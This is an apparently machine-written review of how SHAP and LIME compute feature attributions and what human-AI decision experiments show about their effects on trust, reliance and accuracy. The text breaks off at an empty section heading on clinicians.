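# SHAP and LIME explanations in human-AI decision studies: effects on trust and accuracy

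## How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction, and what a decision study measures

SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For one case, such as a loan application or a product review, they score each input by how far it pushed the prediction up or down. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, where a feature is any input to the model, such as a data field, a word or a patch of an image. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017. Researchers developed both for models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

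Much of the interest in SHAP and LIME comes from work where a model predicts and a person decides. For example, a fraud analyst sees a risk score and decides whether to block a payment, or a judge sees an estimate of the chance of reoffending and decides whether to grant bail. The model is sometimes wrong, and the prediction alone gives little sign of when. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe many researchers' hope that explanations will help the person responsible tell when to trust the model's suggestion and when to doubt it, for example because the stated reasons make no sense. A doctor has some reason to accept a flu prediction based on sneezing and a headache, and has reason to reject one based on the patient's ID number.

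Many experiments have tested that hope. To interpret their results, readers need to know how SHAP and LIME compute their scores, which are more complicated than a bar chart makes them look, and exactly what the experimenters measured.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME only requires submitting inputs to a model and reading its outputs, so it works without access to the model's internals. It is based on the premise that a model whose overall behaviour is very complicated may still behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

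A classifier might estimate the probability that a newsgroup post is about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME explains the estimate for a single post in four steps.

1. Alter the case. LIME treats each word of the post as a switch, on or off, and makes many copies with random sets of words switched off.
2. Query the model. The classifier returns a probability for every copy.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy that lacks two words counts for more than a copy that lacks half the post. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades.
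4. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted outputs. "Sparse" means that only a handful of words, K of them, may have a score other than zero.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible while using at most K words:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *z* an altered copy, *z′* its list of switches and π the closeness weight. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. Finding the best K words exactly is too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose K words with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took around ten minutes.

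The newsgroup classifier was one of their own examples, and it shows the method at its most persuasive. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts held back from training. Yet for one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who reads English can see from these words that something is wrong, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

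Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME when they introduced it. If the model's output changes in a strongly nonlinear way even close to the case, no straight line fits it well, and the scores describe the line better than they describe the model. The switches may also be unable to represent what the model responds to. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint over the whole picture, which no list of present and absent patches can express. The scores may also vary by chance, because the copies are random and a second run draws different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the closeness weights made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation that users should not overlook.

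### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in cooperative game theory, which addressed how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earn it together when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's fair share is the profit she adds when she joins, averaged over the groups she might join.

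Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put the inputs of a model in place of the players. The payoff for a set of inputs S, written v(S), is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the inputs in S. The score of input *i* is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the full set of *d* inputs. The bracket holds the change in expected output when *i* joins the set S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before *i* if all the inputs arrive in random order. So the score is an average: line the inputs up in every possible order, note how much the expected output moves when *i* arrives, and take the mean.

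Suppose a model uses two inputs, A and B, to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. Its expected output is 0.30 with neither input known, 0.40 with only A known, 0.50 with only B known, and 0.80 with both known. The inputs can be added in two orders. A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after B, so its score is the average, 0.20. B adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after A, so its score is 0.30. The two scores sum to 0.50, the difference between the starting value of 0.30 and the prediction of 0.80.

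In this example, A alone raises the output by 0.10 and B alone raises it by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the averaging splits it evenly between them. A reader who sees only bars of 0.20 and 0.30 cannot tell that two fifths of the rise comes from the combination.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the value function v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties one might want. The first, which they call local accuracy, is that the scores plus the starting value equal the prediction. The second is that an input missing from the case scores zero. The third is that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score does not fall.

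LIME belongs to the same additive family, but its closeness weights are a matter of judgement, and its scores can fail these tests. In the loan example, suppose the full case has a weight of 1, the two copies with one input have a weight of ½ each, and the empty copy has a weight of ¼. Fitting a straight-line model with no limit on the number of inputs then gives scores of 0.23 for A and 0.33 for B, on a starting value of 0.21. Before rounding, these add up to 0.78, but the model's output was 0.80. The discrepancy is small, and this is a toy case with weights chosen for illustration, but it shows that two reasonable procedures can turn the same four outputs into different scores.

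KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, keeps LIME's regression and replaces the weights. A copy with |S| of the *d* inputs present gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and the fitted line has to pass exactly through the empty copy and the full one. In the loan example this forces the starting value to 0.30 and the two scores to sum to 0.50. The two remaining copies have equal weight, and the best fit is 0.20 and 0.30, the Shapley values again. The catch is the number of copies. Twenty inputs make over a million combinations, so in practice KernelSHAP works from a sample and returns an estimate.

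SHAP values can be computed faster for models made of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes the algorithm now called TreeSHAP, which goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all the combinations of inputs would end up in each leaf. Its computing time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added input, and it doesn't use sampling.

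### What it means for an input to be absent

Both methods depend on removing inputs, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to replace each removed input. The choice of replacement can change the scores more than the choice of algorithm does.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a simple example to show that an input's score can depend on the reference case, even when the model and prediction stay the same. The model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are zero in the reference case, neither changes the output without the other, and each receives ½. If the first input is already 1 in the reference case and the second is zero, the second receives the whole score and the first receives nothing. The paper calculates this second result with Integrated Gradients, a related attribution method, but the Shapley formula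 gives the same answer.

Chen and colleagues use a model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs to show how arbitrary the comparison can be. One programmer codes male as 0, another codes male as 1, and the two versions of the model give identical outputs for everyone. If the reference case is all zeros, being male scores 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. Using the average of each input as the reference removes this particular problem, but it means comparing the person with someone who is half male and half female.

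SHAP software therefore usually averages over many replacement values, but researchers differ on how to choose them. One approach draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the inputs already known, and produces what Chen and colleagues call marginal Shapley values. The conditional approach draws only values that fit the known inputs. If a patient's weight is known but her body mass index is not, the conditional approach considers only plausible values of the index, while the marginal approach can pair a very heavy patient with the index of a thin one and use the model's prediction for this impossible combination.

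Conditioning, however, can give credit to inputs the model does not use, because knowing one input gives information about every input correlated with it. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a simple linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model did not use seven of the ten inputs, yet all seven received nonzero scores. They also found that estimating conditional Shapley values directly from the data is fragile. When nearly every patient had a unique value on every input, adding a trace of noise was enough to give all ten inputs identical scores.

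Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of possible definitions makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless. Chen and colleagues are less critical. Each version satisfies the Shapley properties for its own definition of v, and they think the two main versions answer different questions. Marginal values describe how the model's formula uses an input, while conditional values describe what information the input carries about the output. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates may well prefer conditional values, while someone debugging the model wants marginal ones. It is less clear which version suits a person who has about a minute to decide a case, and who rarely gets to choose the version.

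Two experiments that both report using SHAP may have shown participants different values, because SHAP can be computed in several ways. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning, then assumed independent inputs to make the computation manageable. KernelSHAP, as usually run, is marginal. TreeSHAP has a marginal version and one that approximates conditioning by following the trees' splits, and the two give different values whenever inputs correlate. Different attribution methods disagree even more. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

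### What participants see

The person making the decision sees almost none of this. For tabular data, they usually see a bar chart with one bar per field, pointing one way if the field raised the prediction and the other way if it lowered it. In the flu example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache are shown as supporting the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Working systems add other information to the chart. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight Shapley variants, fraud analysts saw a risk score with its percentile, a bar chart of Shapley scores, and short plain-language reason codes derived from those scores.

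Explanations of text predictions usually colour the influential words in the passage itself. Bansal and colleagues chose highlights over a separate chart because a chart makes the reader go back and forth between the bars and the passage. They also varied how much to highlight, colouring either only the words that supported the predicted class or also, in a second colour, the words that supported the alternative. In their pilot study, on beer reviews, the highlights came from the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, not from SHAP or LIME. Such evidence is indirect, because it bears more on how people use coloured words than on how they use the output of these two algorithms.

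The participant also cannot check whether the bars are right. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that methods such as LIME and SHAP approximate the model, sometimes disagree with one another, and leave users interpreting explanations "of unknown and varying correctness". The doctor in the flu example can judge whether the reasons look medically sensible, but she cannot tell from the screen whether the model relied on them.

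### The arms of an experiment

A decision study gives participants a series of cases with known answers and varies what help they get. In the full design, one group works without help, a second sees the model's prediction, sometimes with its confidence, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. The second group, the prediction-only arm, matters most for judging explanations, and leaving it out can make an explanation look far better than it is.

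*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. In its experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each attempted ten hard visual puzzles. People without help got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw a model's prediction, either alone or with a written rationale, a heatmap or the model's probabilities. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference among them, though groups this small could have missed a modest effect. A study with only the unaided group and an explanation group would have reported that explanations more than doubled accuracy. The experiment is indirect evidence on SHAP and LIME, because the rationales came from a language model and the heatmaps from occlusion, which hides parts of an image and records how the output changes. Whatever the explanation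 method or group size, a study needs a group that sees only the prediction to measure what the explanation adds.

A decision study can also follow the same people through stages instead of comparing groups. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, could revise after seeing the model's answer, and could revise again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the model's answer (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

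The unaided arm also helps establish whether the collaboration is worthwhile. Bansal and colleagues use the term complementary performance for cases where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. They list earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help, but in every one the model alone would have been more accurate than the team. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews with suspicious words highlighted. The highlights came from the weights of a linear classifier rather than from SHAP or LIME, so this evidence is also indirect. People alone scored 51.1%, the team 74.6% and the model 87.0%. The team was therefore 23.5 points more accurate than unaided people but 12.4 points less accurate than the model.

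Establishing complementary performance requires comparing assisted participants with both the model alone and unaided people, and some designs allow only one of these comparisons. In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from the American law-school admission test, the model was right on 60% of the questions. Participants who saw language-model rationales scored 72.5%, while those who saw only predictions scored 48.5%. There was no unaided group, so there is no way to tell how well participants would have done on their own.

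### Measures of reliance

Accuracy is the result that matters in the end, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Over-reliance is the share of *wrong* predictions that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of *correct* predictions that they reject. Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones.

Consider a yes-or-no task with 100 cases in which the model is right on 80. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

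| | Prediction only | Prediction plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People right, of the 80 cases with a correct prediction | 70 | 74 |
| People right, of the 20 cases with a wrong prediction | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 70% |
| Predictions followed, of 100 | 80 | 88 |

With the explanation, people followed the model in 88 cases instead of 80. They made four more correct decisions where the model was right and four fewer where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not change. They caught only six of the model's twenty mistakes, down from ten, which matters if their role is to catch those mistakes. With or without the explanation, the person and the model together did not beat the model's own 80% accuracy.

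The gains and losses cancel only because of the mix of right and wrong predictions. If the four percentages for under- and over-reliance stay the same but the model is right on 60 cases out of 100, adding the explanation lowers people's accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%. If the model is right on 90, the explanation raises their accuracy from about 84% to 86%. The same change in behaviour can therefore appear as harm, no effect or a benefit, depending on how many wrong predictions the experimenters include.

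A decision study needs to measure how often people follow the model separately for cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong, because the overall rate doesn't determine their accuracy. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) explain why in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In their lending experiment, which used global importance scores from a tree model and not SHAP, each participant judged 12 loans and the model was right on eight. Someone who followed the model eight times could have followed the eight correct recommendations and been right on all 12 loans, or followed all four wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones and been right on only four. The same 66.7% rate of agreement is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%.

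*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Splitting the results by whether the advice was right shows that participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations moved people towards the advice about equally whether it was right or wrong, and according to the paper's analysis, the gain should not be read as people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The explanations were written sentences, so this too is indirect evidence on feature attributions.

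In a yes-or-no task, a participant who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer. When there are more options, she can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure called error recovery, which counts only cases where the participant replaces the model's wrong answer with the correct one.

All these figures are harder to interpret when people see the prediction from the beginning, because a participant whose answer matches the model's may have relied on it or reached the same answer independently. Many studies now ask for a decision before revealing the prediction and then allow a revision. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis (2026) in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used some such sequence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four informative outcomes of this design.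 A person whose correct first answer conflicts with wrong advice can keep that answer or switch, and so can a person whose wrong first answer conflicts with correct advice. Two rates summarise these outcomes. Relative self-reliance is the share of the first kind of case in which people keep their answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of the second kind in which they switch. Cases where the first answer already agreed with the model are excluded because nothing can be inferred from them.

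The definitions sometimes classify the same case differently, so studies that use the same terms are harder to compare than they appear. Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer, the model gives the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. The traditional definition counts this as over-reliance, but the two-stage definition does not, because the advice did not change her answer.

When the answer is a number, such as a house price or a probability, people seldom accept or reject advice outright. They move part of the way. The weight of advice measures how far:

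$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates $200,000, sees the model's estimate of $260,000 and settles on $230,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the model's estimate, and 1 means that they adopted it. The measure is undefined if the person's first estimate equals the model's. It does not show whether changing the estimate was wise, because moving halfway towards a bad estimate gives the same 0.5 as moving halfway towards a good one.

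### Stated trust and actual reliance

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the model, either in addition to measuring their behaviour or instead of it. Raees and Papangelis make the usual distinction between trust, an attitude that people report in a questionnaire, and reliance, a behaviour that an experimenter can observe. Either can be high when the other is low. For example, a clerk may distrust a system but follow it because the job requires it, while an enthusiast may rate it highly mainly because it tends to agree with him.

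The questionnaires also often leave unclear what the user is trusting. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. A single score for "trust in the system" can't separate the two. A good explanation of a bad prediction should lower trust in the prediction, but it might leave trust in the model unchanged or even raise it, since the user has found that she can catch the errors.

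In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between participants. The correlation between stated reliance and using the explanation to reach a decision was weaker, at 0.26. The advice did not come with SHAP or LIME scores, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a study showing that explanations raise stated trust does not show how much more often people took the advice, or whether they took it in the right cases.

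## Whether people read the explanations correctly

A SHAP or LIME chart is meant to help people make decisions by showing them something true about the model. Researchers have separately tested whether people understand the model from these explanations, usually by asking them to find a flaw in it or predict its output. People often find flaws that anybody would recognise. They are much less reliable at predicting the model's output, and they judge their own understanding of the model poorly.

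### The tests in the founding papers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with human participants, using the newsgroup classifier that had learned to rely on message headers. They trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. On posts held back from training, the original was 94% accurate and the cleaned version 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the original was 57.3% accurate and the cleaned version 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have meant picking the worse model.

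Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared the two classifiers' explanations side by side. They saw explanations of six words each for six posts, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. A hundred people took part in each version of the test. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and better with LIME than with a cruder method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. But every group saw explanations, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone.

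In a follow-up, workers repaired the worse classifier by marking words in the LIME explanations for deletion. Ten people made the first edits, and two more rounds building on those edits produced 250 retrained classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work, and accuracy on the web pages rose. The workers had no training in machine learning and only had to recognise words unrelated to religion.

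In the paper's best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students said they trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights, only three trusted the model, and 25 mentioned the snow.

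No group looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so a second look may account for some of that change, but a rise from 12 to 25 is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because participants saw only a bad model, for which less trust was always the right answer. The experiment could not have shown whether LIME's highlights also made people suspicious of good models.

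Lundberg and Lee instead tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do. They asked 30 Mechanical Turk workers to divide the sickness score of a patient with a fever and a cough between the two symptoms. The score was 2 for a patient with both symptoms, 5 for a patient with only one, and 0 for a patient with neither. Another 52 workers divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The prize depended only on the best score.

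The Shapley formula gives each symptom 1 point. A fever adds 5 points if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough, which averages to 1. The formula gives the three men $3, $2 and nothing. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answers with those from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, and found that SHAP matched them much more closely.

This does not show that people can read a SHAP chart, because the workers already knew the rule and never saw a chart. A natural division of credit also may not be what a reader needs. A patient with both symptoms who loses the cough goes from 2 to 5, but someone who sees "+1" beside "cough" will probably expect the score to fall. Applying LIME's regression to the same story, with the closeness weights from the loan example in the previous section, gives each symptom −0.33. That looks odd as a division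 of credit, but the negative sign correctly indicates that the score rises when one symptom goes away.

### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its output, and simulation tests measure this directly. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that these tests are easy to design badly. A LIME display can include the predicted probability, so participants who see the explanation can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, participants can also score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

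Hase and Bansal tried to fix both problems. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified movie reviews as positive or negative. Another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that each model was wrong half the time, so guessing the true answer did not help participants predict the model's output.

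In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

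With the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. With the movie reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point from about 63%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Practice may explain part of the gain on the census data, since participants had two attempts at everything, but people who used the four other explanation methods had the same practice and gained at most about 5 points. The number of comparisons is a better reason for caution. The paper reports twenty of them, and chance alone would be expected to make about one significant at the usual 5% level.

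For one movie review, LIME's weights gave readers no reason to expect that changing three words would reverse the model's prediction. The model classified the original sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It classified the sentence as negative after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had listed five words, including those three, but gave each of the five a weight below 0.04, on a starting value of 0.91. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

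Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating for both kinds of data, including the reviews, where it had no measurable effect on how well people predicted the model. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people were more likely to predict the model correctly after an explanation they rated highly. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the census data was almost the same. A small relationship could still exist, but the ratings are too weakly related to accuracy to replace testing how well people predict the model.

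### How people read the bars

Neither kind of test shows how people use the chart. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 20 undergraduates think aloud while predicting a model's output, then ran a larger experiment online. Some participants saw signed bars, the usual LIME or SHAP display, in which colour shows which of two outputs each input favours. Others saw importance bars, which show how strongly each input supported the model's prediction but not what the model predicted.

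All the students who saw signed bars eventually added up the bars for each side, often looking only at the longest ones, and chose the side with the larger total. One student picked an answer because alcohol had "a very large red bar".

Importance bars led to more varied reasoning. Some students looked for the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values for those inputs. Others recalled which way each input usually pushed the prediction and added up the effects in their heads. A few looked for patterns in the bars, reasoning for example that a wine was type 1 whenever one bar was longer than another. This is a mistake, because the length of a bar depends on the value beside it. Some stopped using the bars and went back to watching a few inputs that seemed to matter.

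The online experiment had 335 participants. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the bars on screen and 18 without them. They did all of this twice. A comparison group never saw the bars. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| | Income (LIME) | Wine quality (LIME) | Forest cover (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars on screen | 85.8% | 83.8% | 94.7% |
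| Importance bars on screen | 80.1% | 65.4% | 61.7% |
| Signed bars in practice, now removed | 79.7% | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| Importance bars in practice, now removed | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.6% |
| Never saw bars | 68.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

The 94.7% score for signed SHAP bars mostly reflects arithmetic. SHAP values and their starting value add up to the model's output, so a person who compares the total length of the red and blue bars can work out the prediction without knowing anything else about the model. Hase and Bansal had tried to prevent this shortcut. After the bars were removed, the same people scored 56.6%, no better than those who had never seen any.

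Bin Rawshan and colleagues nevertheless report that people who had practised with explanations kept a significant advantage after the explanations were removed. Their detailed results support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance bars on the wine data. The other differences could be real, especially the 11 points for signed bars on the income data, because the comparison group was probably only about 16 people per dataset and the study could easily have missed gains of that size. Still, there is little evidence that people gained lasting knowledge of the model.

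To infer how the online participants reasoned, the researchers fitted a simple computer model of each strategy to their answers. When importance bars were on screen, 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched a strategy that ignores the bars. Adding up was the most accurate strategy, but only 32% to 65% of sessions still fitted it after the signed bars disappeared. Each label is inferred from 18 answers, and for people looking at signed bars, a small neural network described the answers better on one of the two measures of fit. The think-aloud sessions are stronger evidence that the strategies exist.

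The accuracy figures also come from a favourable sample, because they exclude 165 people who failed the comprehension questions. Some of these questions only asked people to name the two inputs with the largest effect. A third of the volunteers therefore could not reliably read the interface even after a tutorial.

### When the attributions are wrong

A person can read a chart correctly and still be misled if the chart misrepresents the model. Baer and colleagues tested how much this matters by controlling how correct the explanations were. Their evidence on SHAP and LIME is indirect because they made heatmaps that looked like attributions instead of computing attributions from a model.

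Two hundred participants saw wandering curves of 200 points each and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The supposed AI based its label on a 30-point stretch somewhere in each curve, which contained either an added peak, meaning A, or an added valley, meaning B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap marked only the location, so they still had to judge whether the stretch contained a peak or a valley. For one group, the heatmap covered the right stretch exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch.

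After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants averaged 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with heatmaps that were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% correctness and 52.5% at 55%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but fell little further at 55%, presumably because it was already close to guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, as the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

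The averages don't show how split the participants were. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the rest were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore left no group of high scorers who had worked out how to use the heatmap, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

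Even the 23 successful participants had not all worked out the rule. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 mentioned peaks or valleys. Nine named something else, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. Some of these 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since shapes in an abstract curve are hard to describe.

Users can't rely on how clear an explanation feels to judge whether it is misleading. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. 40% still agreed when the heatmaps were 70% correct, as did 37% when they were 55% correct, although both groups performed barely better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their performance when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly did not correlate with it otherwise.

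Real SHAP and LIME explanations are hard to place on this scale. The researchers could measure overlap with the right answer only because they invented the rule, and no such answer exists for a working credit or fraud model. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor attribution is worse than none.

### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using either the SHAP software or a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and so can be read directly. The researchers planted common faults in the census income data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at exactly that age.

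Eleven data scientists at a large technology company used one of the two tools to explore the data and the model. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, and only four of them questioned the spike at 38. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant took a chart that showed the fault as confirmation that nothing was wrong. After running his own test on age, he concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Several participants also trusted the tools because they were popular, including one who admitted to not fully understanding what SHAP values were.

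In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant on the chart for a single prediction, and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description. More than half got it wrong, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels, and most of the rest just repeated the axis title. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, but SHAP users answered fewer factual questions about the charts correctly and found the work more demanding. Some later researchers have tried to address this problem by rewriting SHAP values as sentences.

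Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the respondents charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the survey, about two thirds of respondents rated the faulty model as ready for deployment.

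People who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the faulty model, as were those with more years of machine learning experience. This is the pattern one would hope for, although Kaur and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and it shows only a correlation. Respondents who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). That link is much stronger than the ones other studies found between ratings and performance, perhaps because the survey's questions were simpler. People can more easily tell whether they have correctly picked out the third most important input on a chart than whether they could predict what the model will do next.

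### What understanding the model can do for a decision

This kind of understanding is most directly useful for decisions about the model itself, such as whether to deploy it or which inputs to remove. A person deciding a single case can already see the prediction, so they don't need to guess it, but they do have to judge whether it is right.

The model was wrong on half of the balanced cases in Hase and Bansal's forward test, so a participant's skill at predicting its output could differ widely from her skill at judging the reviews. A participant who could predict the output every time would have a perfect simulation score, but if she gave the model's answers as her own, she would be right about only half of the reviews. A participant who knew every true answer but nothing about the model would judge every review correctly and predict only about half of the model's outputs.

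To catch a mistake, a person has to connect what the model did with what they know about the task. The students who saw the highlighted snow could do this because they knew that snow doesn't make a husky a wolf. Someone who learns that sulphates raised a wine's predicted quality usually doesn't know enough about wine to do the same. They can describe the model's reasoning accurately but not judge whether it is sound. Baer and colleagues similarly distinguish between an explanation that is correct about the model and one that is correct about the task. In their experiment, the two kinds of correctness always coincided because the AI never made a mistake.

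People who do well on a simulation test do not necessarily make better decisions, and experiments that measure both have found that results on one can be a poor guide to results on the other. Someone who misreads every bar in a SHAP or LIME chart may still decide well by relying on her own expertise or on the model's stated confidence, though in that case the chart did not help her.

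## Clinicians: stated trust, acceptance of advice and accuracy

Unlike most participants in the simulation tests, clinicians know the task. If SHAP helps anyone catch a model's mistakes, it should help them.

Much of the medical research does not measure whether explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate. Papers report that clinicians "accept" or "trust" explained predictions, which can mean that clinicians like the explanation, move towards the model's advice, or decide correctly more often.

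### Liking the explanation

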